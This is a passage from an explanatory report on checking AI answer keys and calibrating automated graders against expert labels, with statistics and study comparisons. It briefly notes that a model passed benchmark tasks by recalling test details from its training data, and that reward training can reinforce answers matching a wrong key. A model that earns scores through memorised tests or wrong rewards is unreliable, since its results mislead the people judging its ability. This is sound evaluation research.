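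None of these rates carries over directly to medical or legal rubrics. The programming tests were written to check one particular repair, not to grade other people's solutions, and FrontierMath's problems are extremely difficult. In a rubric with 11 criteria, one bad criterion also spoils only part of the score. The closest thing to an audit of such rubrics is a check like PRBench's, which measured whether a second expert agreed with the first.

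### Why a wrong key matters more for a better model

Suppose 5 percent of answer keys list a wrong answer in place of the right one, and a model never gives any of those wrong answers. If its true accuracy is $a$, it scores $0.95a$, so a model that is always right scores 95 percent.

| True accuracy | Measured score | Share of failures caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76% | 17% |
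| 95% | 90.25% | 49% |
| 100% | 95% | 100% |

Wrong keys hardly matter when a model is weak, but they account for most of a very strong model's failures. Anyone who studies those failures to learn what the model can't do will mostly be studying mistakes in the key. Something like this seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, which led OpenAI to ask whether the models or the tasks were at fault. If 82 of the 500 tasks are close to impossible, a model can't score much above 84 percent through good programming.

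A model can solve more tasks by remembering material from its training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI concluded that scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training.

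Faulty keys can also inflate scores. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If between 27.4 and 34.1 percent of the tasks are broken, then at least 8 to 14 points of that 80.3 came from broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. On others, the models may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

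In training, a wrong key can teach the model the wrong answer as well as misreport its ability. Suppose the tax adviser carelessly writes 1,800 instead of 1,350, and a program checks the figure. If all eight attempts at the question answer 1,350, they all get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing. But if one attempt makes the adviser's mistake, it gets a reward of 1. Under GRPO, the algorithm introduced earlier, its advantage is +2.65, while each of the seven correct attempts gets −0.38. In general, when a fraction $q$ of attempts match the key, the advantage of each matching attempt is $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, so training reinforces each one more strongly when the mistake is rarer.

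As a model improves, it learns less from questions with correct keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and the model answers the other 950 correctly 99 percent of the time. If it attempts each question eight times, only about 73 of those 950 will have some attempts marked right and others marked wrong. The rest teach it nothing. If the model gives the key's wrong answer in 5 percent of its attempts at the 50 bad questions, about 17 of those will also have mixed results. The 5 percent of questions with wrong keys therefore make up almost a fifth of the questions that change the model. These rates are invented, but wrong keys would account for a disproportionate share for any model that has nearly mastered its training questions.

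### When both experts are right

An adviser who counts twelve months instead of nine will admit the mistake once a colleague points it out. An adviser who believes that the brother's two nights rule out any deduction may not change her mind, and may have good reasons. Both cases appear in the data as two experts with different verdicts.

Such differences are large even among people with the same training. Nagl reports that 15 or 16 markers graded 15 scripts from a German mock exam with a model solution but no points scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. In a Thai bar exam study, agreement among three examiners was only .36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but .75 where the grading rules were explicit. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from gaps in the rules rather than careless marking, and a better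 key can close some of those gaps.

Even when graders use the same criteria, how often they agree depends partly on the answer they are grading. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians grade the same answers from 11 models against the same criteria, with 82,500 verdicts in each group. Agreement, measured by macro F1, ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model had written the answers. The worst cases often involved plausible answers that left something unsaid, such as when to go to hospital or how to follow up, because one doctor would take the point as implied and another would want it written down.

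Adjudication is the usual way to settle a dispute. Two experts grade independently, and a third decides where they differ, as in the new American bar exam. This takes extra time only for disputed answers. It works well when the disagreement comes from a careless mistake, but when the experts have a real difference of opinion, the third expert's view becomes the ground truth.

Averaging or voting uses more people. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was .58, and that of the average of all 17 was .96. This is what a standard formula predicts for $k$ graders, each with reliability $\rho$:

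$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The average of three professors' grades would have a reliability of .81. Averaging removes random differences between graders, but a reliable average isn't necessarily correct, and a majority vote marks a defensible minority view as wrong. The Thai study shows a possible effect on automated graders. On a point the rules didn't cover, 22 of 26 scored in or near the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible.

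One version of HealthBench covers only 34 behaviours on which physicians strongly agree, and it keeps 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations. Leaving out disputed points makes the verdicts more trustworthy but also removes the cases where medical judgment is hardest.

A developer can also record how the experts split. If three of five advisers accept the deduction and two reject it, the key can give 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. This is useful in an evaluation because it shows readers which questions divide the experts. In training it may make no difference, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts. If the attempts differ only in this conclusion, 0.6 and 0.4 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0, and the model still learns to side with the majority.

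To avoid that, the key has to give both conclusions the same credit and reward the argument for each. Nagl recommends this for law exams but notes that it complicates the total. Under the adviser's rubric, an attempt that argues well for no deduction gets at most 6 points out of 10, because it can't earn the 4 for the figure. Removing those 4 from the total would give it 6 out of 6 for doing less work. Somebody has to judge which performances on the two paths are comparable.

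### Can models check the keys?

Models help to find errors. An AI-assisted review prompted Epoch to correct FrontierMath. OpenAI's filter for SWE-bench Pro was accurate in the tasks it flagged, since "not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common verdict on any of the 286. OpenAI says such checks used to be too expensive or impractical at this scale.

The models also missed faults, and the researcher working from the agents' summaries counted 49 fewer broken tasks than the engineers did. The biggest gap was in tests that let incomplete fixes through. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent review. An audit that starts from a model's failures, as the one of SWE-bench Verified did, will overlook such tests. A developer that repairs only the keys that reject good answers will raise its models' scores and leave the undeserved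 passes in place.

In all three audits, people made the final decision. In programming, they could decide fairly quickly because a model can supply evidence that is easier to check than to find. Once an agent has pointed out that the tests require a function called get_annotation, an engineer needs only a few minutes to confirm that the name appears nowhere in the task. A counterexample in mathematics can also be easier to check than to find.

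When a model flags a criterion as wrong, and the criterion concerns the brother's two nights or when a patient should go to hospital, the model can offer only an argument. A tax adviser or physician has to judge that argument, and another may judge it differently. A second model could settle the dispute faster, but its agreement adds little evidence if the two models share the same training. For such keys, models can shorten the list of criteria that experts need to recheck, so the experts spend most of their time on the disputes.

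## How is an automated grader checked against experts, and how many expert labels does that take?

Grader calibration starts with a sample of answers that both the experts and the automated grader have marked. An expert's verdict on one answer is called a *label*. Labels are the expensive part of the check, because 200 of them take 50 hours of expert time at the 15 minutes per verdict assumed earlier.

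Suppose a model answers 2,000 tax questions and gets 85 percent of them right. The automated grader passes 87 percent of the right answers and fails 70 percent of the wrong ones. If experts also graded all 2,000 answers, the comparison would look like this.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1,479 | 221 | 1,700 |
| Wrong answers | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 1,569 | 431 | 2,000 |

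### What the usual statistics measure

*Sensitivity* is the share of right answers that the grader passes, here 87 percent. *Specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 70 percent. *Raw agreement* is the share of all answers on which the grader and the experts agree, here (1,479 + 210)/2,000, or 84.5 percent. *Grader bias* is the score the grader reports minus the true score. This grader passes 78.5 percent of the answers, so its bias is about −6.5 points.

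Raw agreement can be misleading. A program that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the experts 85 percent of the time, slightly more often than this grader does. Cohen's kappa corrects for that by subtracting the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce from the observed agreement $p_o$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the experts and the grader passed answers at random, each at their usual rate, they would agree on 69.9 percent of them (0.85 × 0.7845 + 0.15 × 0.2155). Kappa is therefore (0.8445 − 0.699)/(1 − 0.699), or about 0.48. Kappa is 0 for the program that passes everything.

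Macro F1 handles the same problem by giving wrong answers as much weight as right ones. The F1 score for a verdict is twice the number of times the grader and the experts both gave it, divided by the number of times the grader gave it plus the number of times the experts did. For "right" that is 2,958/3,269, or 0.90. For "wrong" it is 420/731, or 0.57, because more than half of the 431 answers that the grader fails are right. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the program that passes everything.

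Kappa and macro F1 also depend on the model being tested. In the next table, the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed and only the model changes.

| Model's true score | Reported score | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.5% | 78.5% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 85% | 78.5% | 84.5% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 84.2% | 86.2% | 0.28 | 0.63 |

As the model improves, raw agreement rises while kappa falls by half, even though the grader hasn't changed. Kappas from different sets of answers therefore aren't directly comparable. Sensitivity and specificity are easier to apply to a new set of answers, so most correction methods are based on them.

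A grader's agreement with experts only limits how biased it can be. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader with agreement $r$ can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by as much as $1-r$. With 90 percent agreement, the grader could report anything from 75 to 95 percent for a model that is right 85 percent of the time. If the bias can differ from model to model, the order of two models is certain only when they are more than 20 points apart. The best models often differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions a developer would need agreement above 99 percent to rank them.

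An automated grader can even rank models in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose a grader uses its own answers as the key, and every model it grades answers correctly all the questions the grader does, plus some more. Each extra right answer contradicts the key and counts as an error, so the best model gets the lowest score. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ranking was badly out of order, even though Llama got 79 percent of the questions right.

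### Correcting the reported score

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards to the true score. The grader's passes consist of the right answers it recognises and the wrong ones it misses:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

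In the example, this is (0.7845 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.87 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.4845/0.57, or 85 percent. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for automated graders, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a sample that experts have labelled.

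The denominator, 0.57 here, is also the factor by which the grader shrinks differences between models. If a new model raises true accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, the reported score rises only from 78.5 to 81.3 percent, less than three points. The grader also overrates models whose true score is below about 70 percent and underrates those above it.

The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the grader then passes right and wrong answers equally often. When the sum is close to 1, small errors in the estimated rates cause large errors in the result. A small sample may also contain no wrong answers, which makes it impossible to estimate specificity. In the example, a random sample of 20 answers has a 4 percent chance of this.

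The most serious failure occurs when the grader's error rates change between the checked sample and the new work. Suppose the next model is also right 85 percent of the time but makes mistakes that are harder to spot, so the grader's specificity falls from 70 to 50 percent. The grader now passes 81.5 percent of the answers. The formula still uses the old specificity, so it estimates the model's accuracy at 90.3 percent. The developer sees a five-point improvement that didn't happen, and only new expert labels would reveal the mistake. Training a model against the grader is especially likely to cause such a shift.

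The correction formula still works when the share of right answers differs between the labelled sample and the new model's output. A simpler method, which measures the grader's bias on the sample and subtracts it from later scores, does not. Suppose half the answers in the experts' sample were right. The grader would pass 58.5 percent of the sample, a bias of +8.5 points. Subtracting 8.5 from the 78.5 percent that the grader reports for the new model gives 70 percent, which is 15 points too low. The formula still gives the correct 85 percent, because it takes only the grader's two error rates from the sample, not the share of right answers.

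In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the formula stayed unbiased under this kind of shift, unlike the alternatives. Their result assumes that the grader treats all right answers alike and all wrong answers alike. They acknowledge that length and style may affect its verdicts. If they do, a sample that differs from the new work in either will give the wrong error rates.

### When experts do better alone

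When experts label a sample, they also measure the model's score on it, so the developer could report that score and ignore the automated grader. Whether correcting the grader's score improves on this depends on how uncertain the grader's estimated error rates are.

With unlimited automated grades, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(q_1 + q_0 - 1)^2}\left[\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right]$$

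Here $\theta$ is the true score, $q_1$ is the sensitivity, $q_0$ is the specificity, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers the experts have labelled. In the example, a random sample of 200 would contain about 170 right and 30 wrong answers, which would give the corrected score a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±8.7 points. Estimating the score from the experts' verdicts on those 200 answers alone would give ±4.9 points. Running the grader on millions more answers wouldn't narrow the corrected score's interval, since the uncertainty comes from the labels.

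Lee and colleagues say about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but their example is a favourable case. The grader passes 30 percent of the answers, exactly the share it would pass if every answer were wrong, so the corrected score is zero and the interval can extend only upwards. For the tax model, a 10-point interval would take about 600 labels with the correction and about 200 with expert grading alone.

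Choosing which answers to label can narrow the interval a little. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot sample of ten right and ten wrong answers, then using the estimated error rates to divide the remaining labels. In the example, about 30 percent of the labels would go to wrong answers, giving an interval of ±8.8 points, compared with ±10.1 for an equal split. A random sample happens to do about as well here.

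The correction does better when the grader is accurate enough and the model's true score isn't too close to 0 or 100 percent. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85 percent for the correction to do better at any true score. When both are 90 percent, it does better only for models with true scores between about 17 and 83 percent.

Lee and colleagues estimated these rates for seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None of the graders was good enough to beat human-only grading, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough, probably because the verdicts there were easier to get right. Neither result is much evidence about expert fields, because the Chatbot Arena labels come from ordinary users.

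The same trade-off appears when a developer wants to certify that a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate the grader reports, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Suppose the limit for the tax model is 25 percent, and experts have marked 15 of 100 answers wrong. If the true failure rate were 25 percent, this grader would fail 27.3 percent of answers. Allowing for uncertainty lowers that limit to 20.6 percent. The grader fails 21.5 percent, so the developer can't certify the model. Yet the developer could certify it with a standard test on the experts' 100 labels alone, because 15 failures in 100 is convincingly below 25 percent.

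If the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 26.5 percent for 10,000 automated grades, and the model would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "oracle gap", and all the practical methods they tested had it. They prove that their test beats direct human grading once the grader is good enough. They also value the test partly for diagnosing graders, because it shows both error rates.

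### How much automated grades can add

The correction formula uses the labels only to learn about the grader. It discards what they reveal directly about the model, which is why it can do worse than the labels alone. *Prediction-powered inference* uses both kinds of information. Let $\bar{s}_n$ be the share of $n$ labelled answers that the experts pass, $\bar{g}_n$ the share of the same answers that the grader passes, and $\bar{g}_N$ the share of a much larger set that the grader passes. The estimate is

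$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{s}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_N - \bar{g}_n)$$

The second term adjusts for luck in the sample. Suppose the experts pass 82 percent of 200 answers, while the grader passes 76 percent of the same 200 and 78.5 percent of answers in general. The sample was probably a little harder than usual, so the estimate should go up. With $\lambda$ = 0.43, the best value for this grader, it rises by about one point to 83 percent.

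How much this helps depends on the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. If $N$ is so large that $\bar{g}_N$ has no noticeable error, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(s) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(s,g) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(g)\right]$$

where $s$ and $g$ are the expert's and the grader's verdicts on one answer, each 1 or 0. This is smallest when $\lambda = \text{Cov}(s,g)/\text{Var}(g)$. Substituting that value gives $\text{Var}(s)(1-\rho^2)/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $s$ and $g$. Expert grading alone has a variance of $\text{Var}(s)/n$. The automated grades therefore multiply the value of the labels by at most

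$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples of pass-or-fail verdicts. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.495 and $\rho^2$ about 0.245, so the factor is 1.32. The 200 labels therefore give as precise an estimate as about 265 would without the grader, and the interval shrinks from ±4.9 to ±4.3 points. If the model were right 95 percent of the time, the same grader would give a factor of only 1.13.

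With a random sample and unlimited automated grades, the correction formula's variance is $(1-\rho^2)/\rho^2$ times that of expert grading alone, or 3.1 times in the example. Its variance is lower than that of expert grading alone only when $\rho^2$ is above one half, which is also when the factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$ exceeds 2.

Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader's raw agreement with the experts is at least 50 percent but no higher than the model's true score, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half and the factor cannot exceed 2. The example just meets this condition, with agreement of 84.5 percent and a true score of 85 percent.

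Counting errors shows why. The model gave 300 wrong answers, so a grader whose agreement is no higher than the model's score must make at least 300 errors. If it catches 210 of the wrong answers and misses 90, it must also fail at least 210 right answers. However many wrong answers it catches, it fails at least as many right ones, so at most half of the answers it fails are really wrong. If the grader's verdicts are positively correlated with the experts', $\rho^2$ cannot exceed the share of failed answers that are really wrong, so it is also at most half. The requirement of at least 50 percent agreement excludes graders that are wrong so reliably that a developer could use the reverse of their verdicts.

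The limit depends on how the grader's agreement with experts compares with the model's score, so it can apply even when agreement is high. If the model is right 98 percent of the time, a grader that agrees with experts 97 percent of the time can at most double the value of their labels. Agreement can also be high when the grader adds nothing. If a model is right 95 percent of the time and a program passes a random 95 percent of its answers, the program agrees with the experts on 90.5 percent of them. Its bias is zero, but its correlation with the experts' grades is also zero, which makes the factor 1.

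Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor from existing benchmark results. On MMLU, they used one model's answers as the key for grading another's. The factor was often well below 2, and it stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B. It reached 2 only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers in pairs, the factor with GPT-4 as grader came close to 2 for some models but never reached it.

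Letting the grader give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as grader, the factor rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy was 5 percent lower, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, so the measured factors may not hold for current ones, but the theorem doesn't depend on the models.

The best way around the limit is to make grading easier than answering. When the grader makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many errors as the model, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$. If agreement in the example rose to 95 percent, the grader would make a third as many errors as the model, and the automated grades could multiply the value of the labels by up to 6. A good answer key can do this, since comparing an answer with a worked solution is often easier than solving the problem. The advantage shrinks as the model improves,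 unless the grader's error rate falls just as fast.

The theorem applies to unbiased measurement of a model's average score, so it doesn't imply that training on automated grades can at most double the value of expert labels. In training, each attempt gets its own reward. Correcting the average doesn't identify which attempts the grader marked wrongly, so it doesn't improve those rewards. An imperfect grader can still be a useful source of reward even if it adds little to a measurement.

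### Making the most of few labels

A method can go beyond the theorem by accepting some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the grader's two error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that the labels make plausible. The range is wide when there are few labels and narrows as more are added. If it misses the true error rates, the estimate will be somewhat biased, but the restriction also keeps a handful of unusual labels from pushing the estimate to an absurd value.

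This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Estimating the rates separately for answers the grader was more and less confident about reduced it by up to about 30 percent compared with the best competing method. Mean squared error is normally inversely proportional to the number of labels, so matching those reductions by adding labels would take up to about 10 and 40 percent more of them. Shen and colleagues found the largest gains where labels were scarcest.

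Adding graders doesn't necessarily help. Seven pass-or-fail graders can produce 128 combinations of verdicts, so 200 labels average fewer than two per combination, and many combinations get none. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared a full table of such combinations with simpler methods that weight or average the graders' verdicts. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons on four benchmarks, clearly so in 11. The full table did better on artificial data in which the right verdict depended on a particular combination of six graders, once there were enough labels to cover the combinations. Labels are also needed to choose the graders and validate the choice, so a panel can take more expert time than a single grader.

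All these methods correct the score but leave the grader unchanged. Labels can also improve the grader itself, and very few can be enough. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, had a language model write short programs that grade how relevant documents are to a search topic. They compared the programs' grades with trained human assessors' grades using Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it can handle more than two graders and give partial credit for near misses on a scale.

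Showing the model 16 human labels per topic before it wrote the programs raised alpha by 0.096 to 0.166 on the three collections used to develop and pilot the method. On one of them, it rose from 0.61 to 0.76. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade on the scale. On three later collections, alpha rose by 0.03 to 0.15.

The choice of documents to label mattered more than the number of labels. Giving the model labels for the three documents that a standard keyword search ranked highest hardly changed alpha, probably because those documents didn't cover all the grades. This points to a weakness in the main result. Agichtein and colleagues could choose 16 documents that covered every grade only because assessors had already graded the collection. A developer without existing grades would have to grade more than 16 documents to find such a set.

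The balanced sample also caused errors in some other methods. On one collection, only 3.5 percent of the documents were relevant, but more than half of the labelled examples were, so graders fitted to those examples marked far too many documents as relevant. For the program-writing method, Agichtein and colleagues tried four ways of repairing the programs by showing the model their errors on labelled documents, but none improved agreement on new documents.

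### When the experts disagree with each other

So far the experts' verdict has counted as the truth. If three tax advisers disagree about the brother's two nights, somebody has to decide who is right before sensitivity or specificity can be calculated. An alternative is to check whether the automated grader agrees with the advisers as well as one adviser agrees with the others.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Suppose advisers A, B and C and the automated grader all mark the same 100 answers. The test first sets A aside and checks, answer by answer, whether A or the grader agrees more with B and C. Suppose the grader agrees more on 12 answers, A on 20, and they tie on 68. Ties count for both, so the grader matches or beats A on 80 answers, and A matches or beats the grader on 88.

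The developer then runs a statistical test of whether the grader trails A by less than a margin $\varepsilon$, which reflects how much cheaper the grader is. The developer repeats the procedure with B and then C set aside, adjusting for the number of tests. If the grader passes against at least half of the advisers, the developer may use it in place of an adviser.

The margin can decide the outcome. In this example, the grader trails A by 8 points. It passes against A with a margin of 20 points, at least before the adjustment for multiple tests, but fails with a margin of 10. Calderon and colleagues used 20 points for experts and 10 for crowd workers because experts cost more. That makes the test most lenient in the fields where mistakes are likely to do the most harm. A developer that cares more about errors than about cost should choose a smaller margin.

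The test needs at least three people. Usually, 50 to 100 answers were enough with the 20-point margin, and about 100 to 150 with a 10-point margin. If three advisers each graded 100 answers at 15 minutes per answer, the check would take 75 hours of their combined time. Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten sets of human verdicts. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results also varied within a single task. On images of skin lesions, all the models they could test passed for judgments about colour but had difficulty with judgments about shape.

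The original test requires the same people to grade every answer, which many projects can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human verdicts per answer, replaces one with the automated grader's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, before and after. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10 percent. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the mixed group's alpha may fall to 0.56.

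About 100 answers were often enough for this test too. Across 18 models and 20 sets of human verdicts, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. That rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues used each model's best prompt out of five, but the higher number may be slightly inflated because picking the best of five prompts makes a lucky pass more likely.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied Calderon and colleagues' test to six automated graders in German law, where examiners often differ widely. Two of the six passed on solutions written by people. Wide disagreement among human graders makes the comparison noisier, so an automated grader is less likely to pass.

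Passing the test shows only that a grader agrees with the group as a whole. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for verdicts such as pass or fail, the ideal grader under their test always gives the majority's verdict, so a grader can score perfectly without ever reflecting a minority view. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running their test separately within each group whose view should count. This requires at least three verdicts per answer from each group, so accounting for minority views takes more expert time than checking agreement with the majority.

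## How closely do automated graders agree with experts?

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) tested GPT-4 as a grader on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots. GPT-4 and people each chose the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with the people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

Since 2025, several teams have compared automated graders with experts on professional work, mostly by having both apply the same criteria to the same answers. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026, *MKA*) describe a Google DeepMind test in which AI agents read blueprints, X-rays, charts and maps, then produce a file such as a spreadsheet or report. Three experts marked one deliverable from each of 50 tasks against a rubric. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026, *JHealthBench-L*) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine and had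 pairs of physicians mark answers to most of them. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written search summaries and repeated OpenAI's check of the HealthBench grader.

The table shows their results alongside those of tests from earlier sections. Figures in the same row are comparable, but a kappa of 0.60 can't be compared with an agreement of 66 percent because they are different measures.

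| Study | Work graded | Sample | Statistic | Grader and expert | Expert and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Whole deliverables in 44 occupations | 208 tasks, three experts per deliverable | Agreement, with half credit for near misses | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Singh and colleagues | Single criteria, files from nine sectors | 50 deliverables, three experts each | Agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |
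| Akyürek and colleagues | Single criteria, law and finance | 101 tasks, two experts each | Kappa | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | The same | The same | Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Single criteria, medical answers | 3,000 physician-graded examples | Macro F1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Single criteria, research reports | 303 reports, nine annotators | Macro F1, met or not met | 0.72–0.76 | Not reported |
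| Sharma and colleagues | The same | The same | Macro F1, with partial credit | 0.53–0.57 | Not reported |
| Hisada and colleagues | Single criteria, medical answers in Japanese | 997 criteria, two physicians | Balanced F1 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.76 |
| Nagl and colleagues | Whole solutions, German law | 45 solutions, three experts each | Kappa on pass or fail | 0.60 | Not reported |

The law and finance comparison is among the fairest, because each automated grader was compared with the same two experts on the same answers. o4-mini and GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, differences small enough to call a tie. A third grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored lower on both measures, so the result depends on which model is used.

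OpenAI reported a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as a grader on HealthBench, and Agnoli and colleagues got 0.707. Because they reused the verdicts of HealthBench's physicians, their result confirms OpenAI's calculation but adds no new medical opinions.

### Facts, judgment and partial credit

Singh and colleagues took their agreement formula from GDPval. The formula scores each pair of verdicts as 1 minus the difference between them, then averages the scores. In GDPval, a verdict is 1 if the model's deliverable beats the human one, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50 percent. The actual grader scored 65.7 percent, at most 16 points higher. In the DeepMind study, random marking at the observed pass rates would produce 57.6 percent agreement, and the grader reached 96.2 percent.

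The two graders had very different jobs. Each criterion in MKA states the expected value and how far an answer may depart from it, so the grader doesn't need to see the task's input files. GDPval's graders had to compare whole pieces of work, and the experts often considered layout, style and relevance as well as accuracy, so two accountants who agree on what a cell should contain can still prefer different spreadsheets.

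Singh and colleagues also made agreement easier by testing only criteria with weights of 3 to 5 on a five-point scale, which left out minor formatting checks. The three experts were unanimous on 99.7 percent of the criteria. The grader disagreed with an expert on 3.8 percent of verdicts, nearly twenty times the 0.2 percent rate at which two experts disagreed. Singh and colleagues correctly report that the grader reached 96.4 percent of the human level. At the same error rate, the grader would get nearly three verdicts wrong on a typical MKA rubric, which has about 71 criteria.

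Business decisions are at the other extreme. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had 47 experts write 413 questions from their own experience in European companies. Two experts independently graded the answers of six models by marking a checklist, scoring five general qualities and ranking the answers by preference. The study measures how similarly two experts ordered the answers with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that both experts put in the same order is

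$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

Experts agreed slightly more when they used a checklist of specific requirements. Tau was 0.43 for rankings based on the checklist, 0.35 for those based on general scores and 0.34 for direct preference. This means two experts agreed on about 72 percent of pairs of answers when they used the checklist and 67 percent when they ranked the answers directly, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

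Arnal and colleagues conclude that automatic measurements also fall short on such questions and that human evaluation is the better basis for judging models. It is hard to say how far short they fall, because the experts disagreed on about a third of the pairs, and a grader that contradicts one expert may well agree with another. Arnal and colleagues also used an automated grader to filter the questions, keeping only those on which a small model met at most 60 percent of the checklist. A question could have passed this filter because the grader was too harsh, so automated grading may look worse on this collection than it would on ordinary business questions.

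Partial credit lowers agreement further. Sharma and colleagues first let graders and annotators mark a criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, then counted partial satisfaction as failure. Macro F1 was about 0.55 with three verdicts and 0.74 with two. These raw scores exaggerate the effect, because guessing each verdict as often as annotators gave it would score one third with three verdicts and one half with two. On a scale from guessing to perfect agreement, the graders got about a third of the way with partial credit and nearly half of the way without it.

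The wording of the criteria also affects agreement. Adding short examples, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised macro F1 on two-way verdicts by one to three points. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered macro F1 from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, which is close to guessing. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the expanded versions drifted from the original meaning. They also report that their best grader remained at least 12 to 17 points below the best human agreement, a much larger gap than in the law and finance study.

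### Human solutions and model solutions

In training, automated graders mark work written by models. The German law study suggests that success on human work may not carry over.

Nagl and colleagues collected three solutions to each of 15 exam cases. One came from a person working without AI, one from a person who could use any AI model, and one from a model alone. Three legal experts from a pool of five reviewed each solution without knowing its source, and the person who had written the case gave a fourth review. Everyone used the same rubric, which awards up to 100 points across ten areas, including the correct result, the legal basis and the application of the law to the facts. The automated graders also had a reference solution.

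Across the whole set, the main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, gave scores that were typically 10.8 points away from the average of the three reviewers. The reviewers' own highest and lowest scores were 23.9 points apart on average. If reviewers' scores follow a normal distribution, a fourth reviewer would typically land about 13 points from the average of the other three, so on this measure the grader did slightly better than another human would have.

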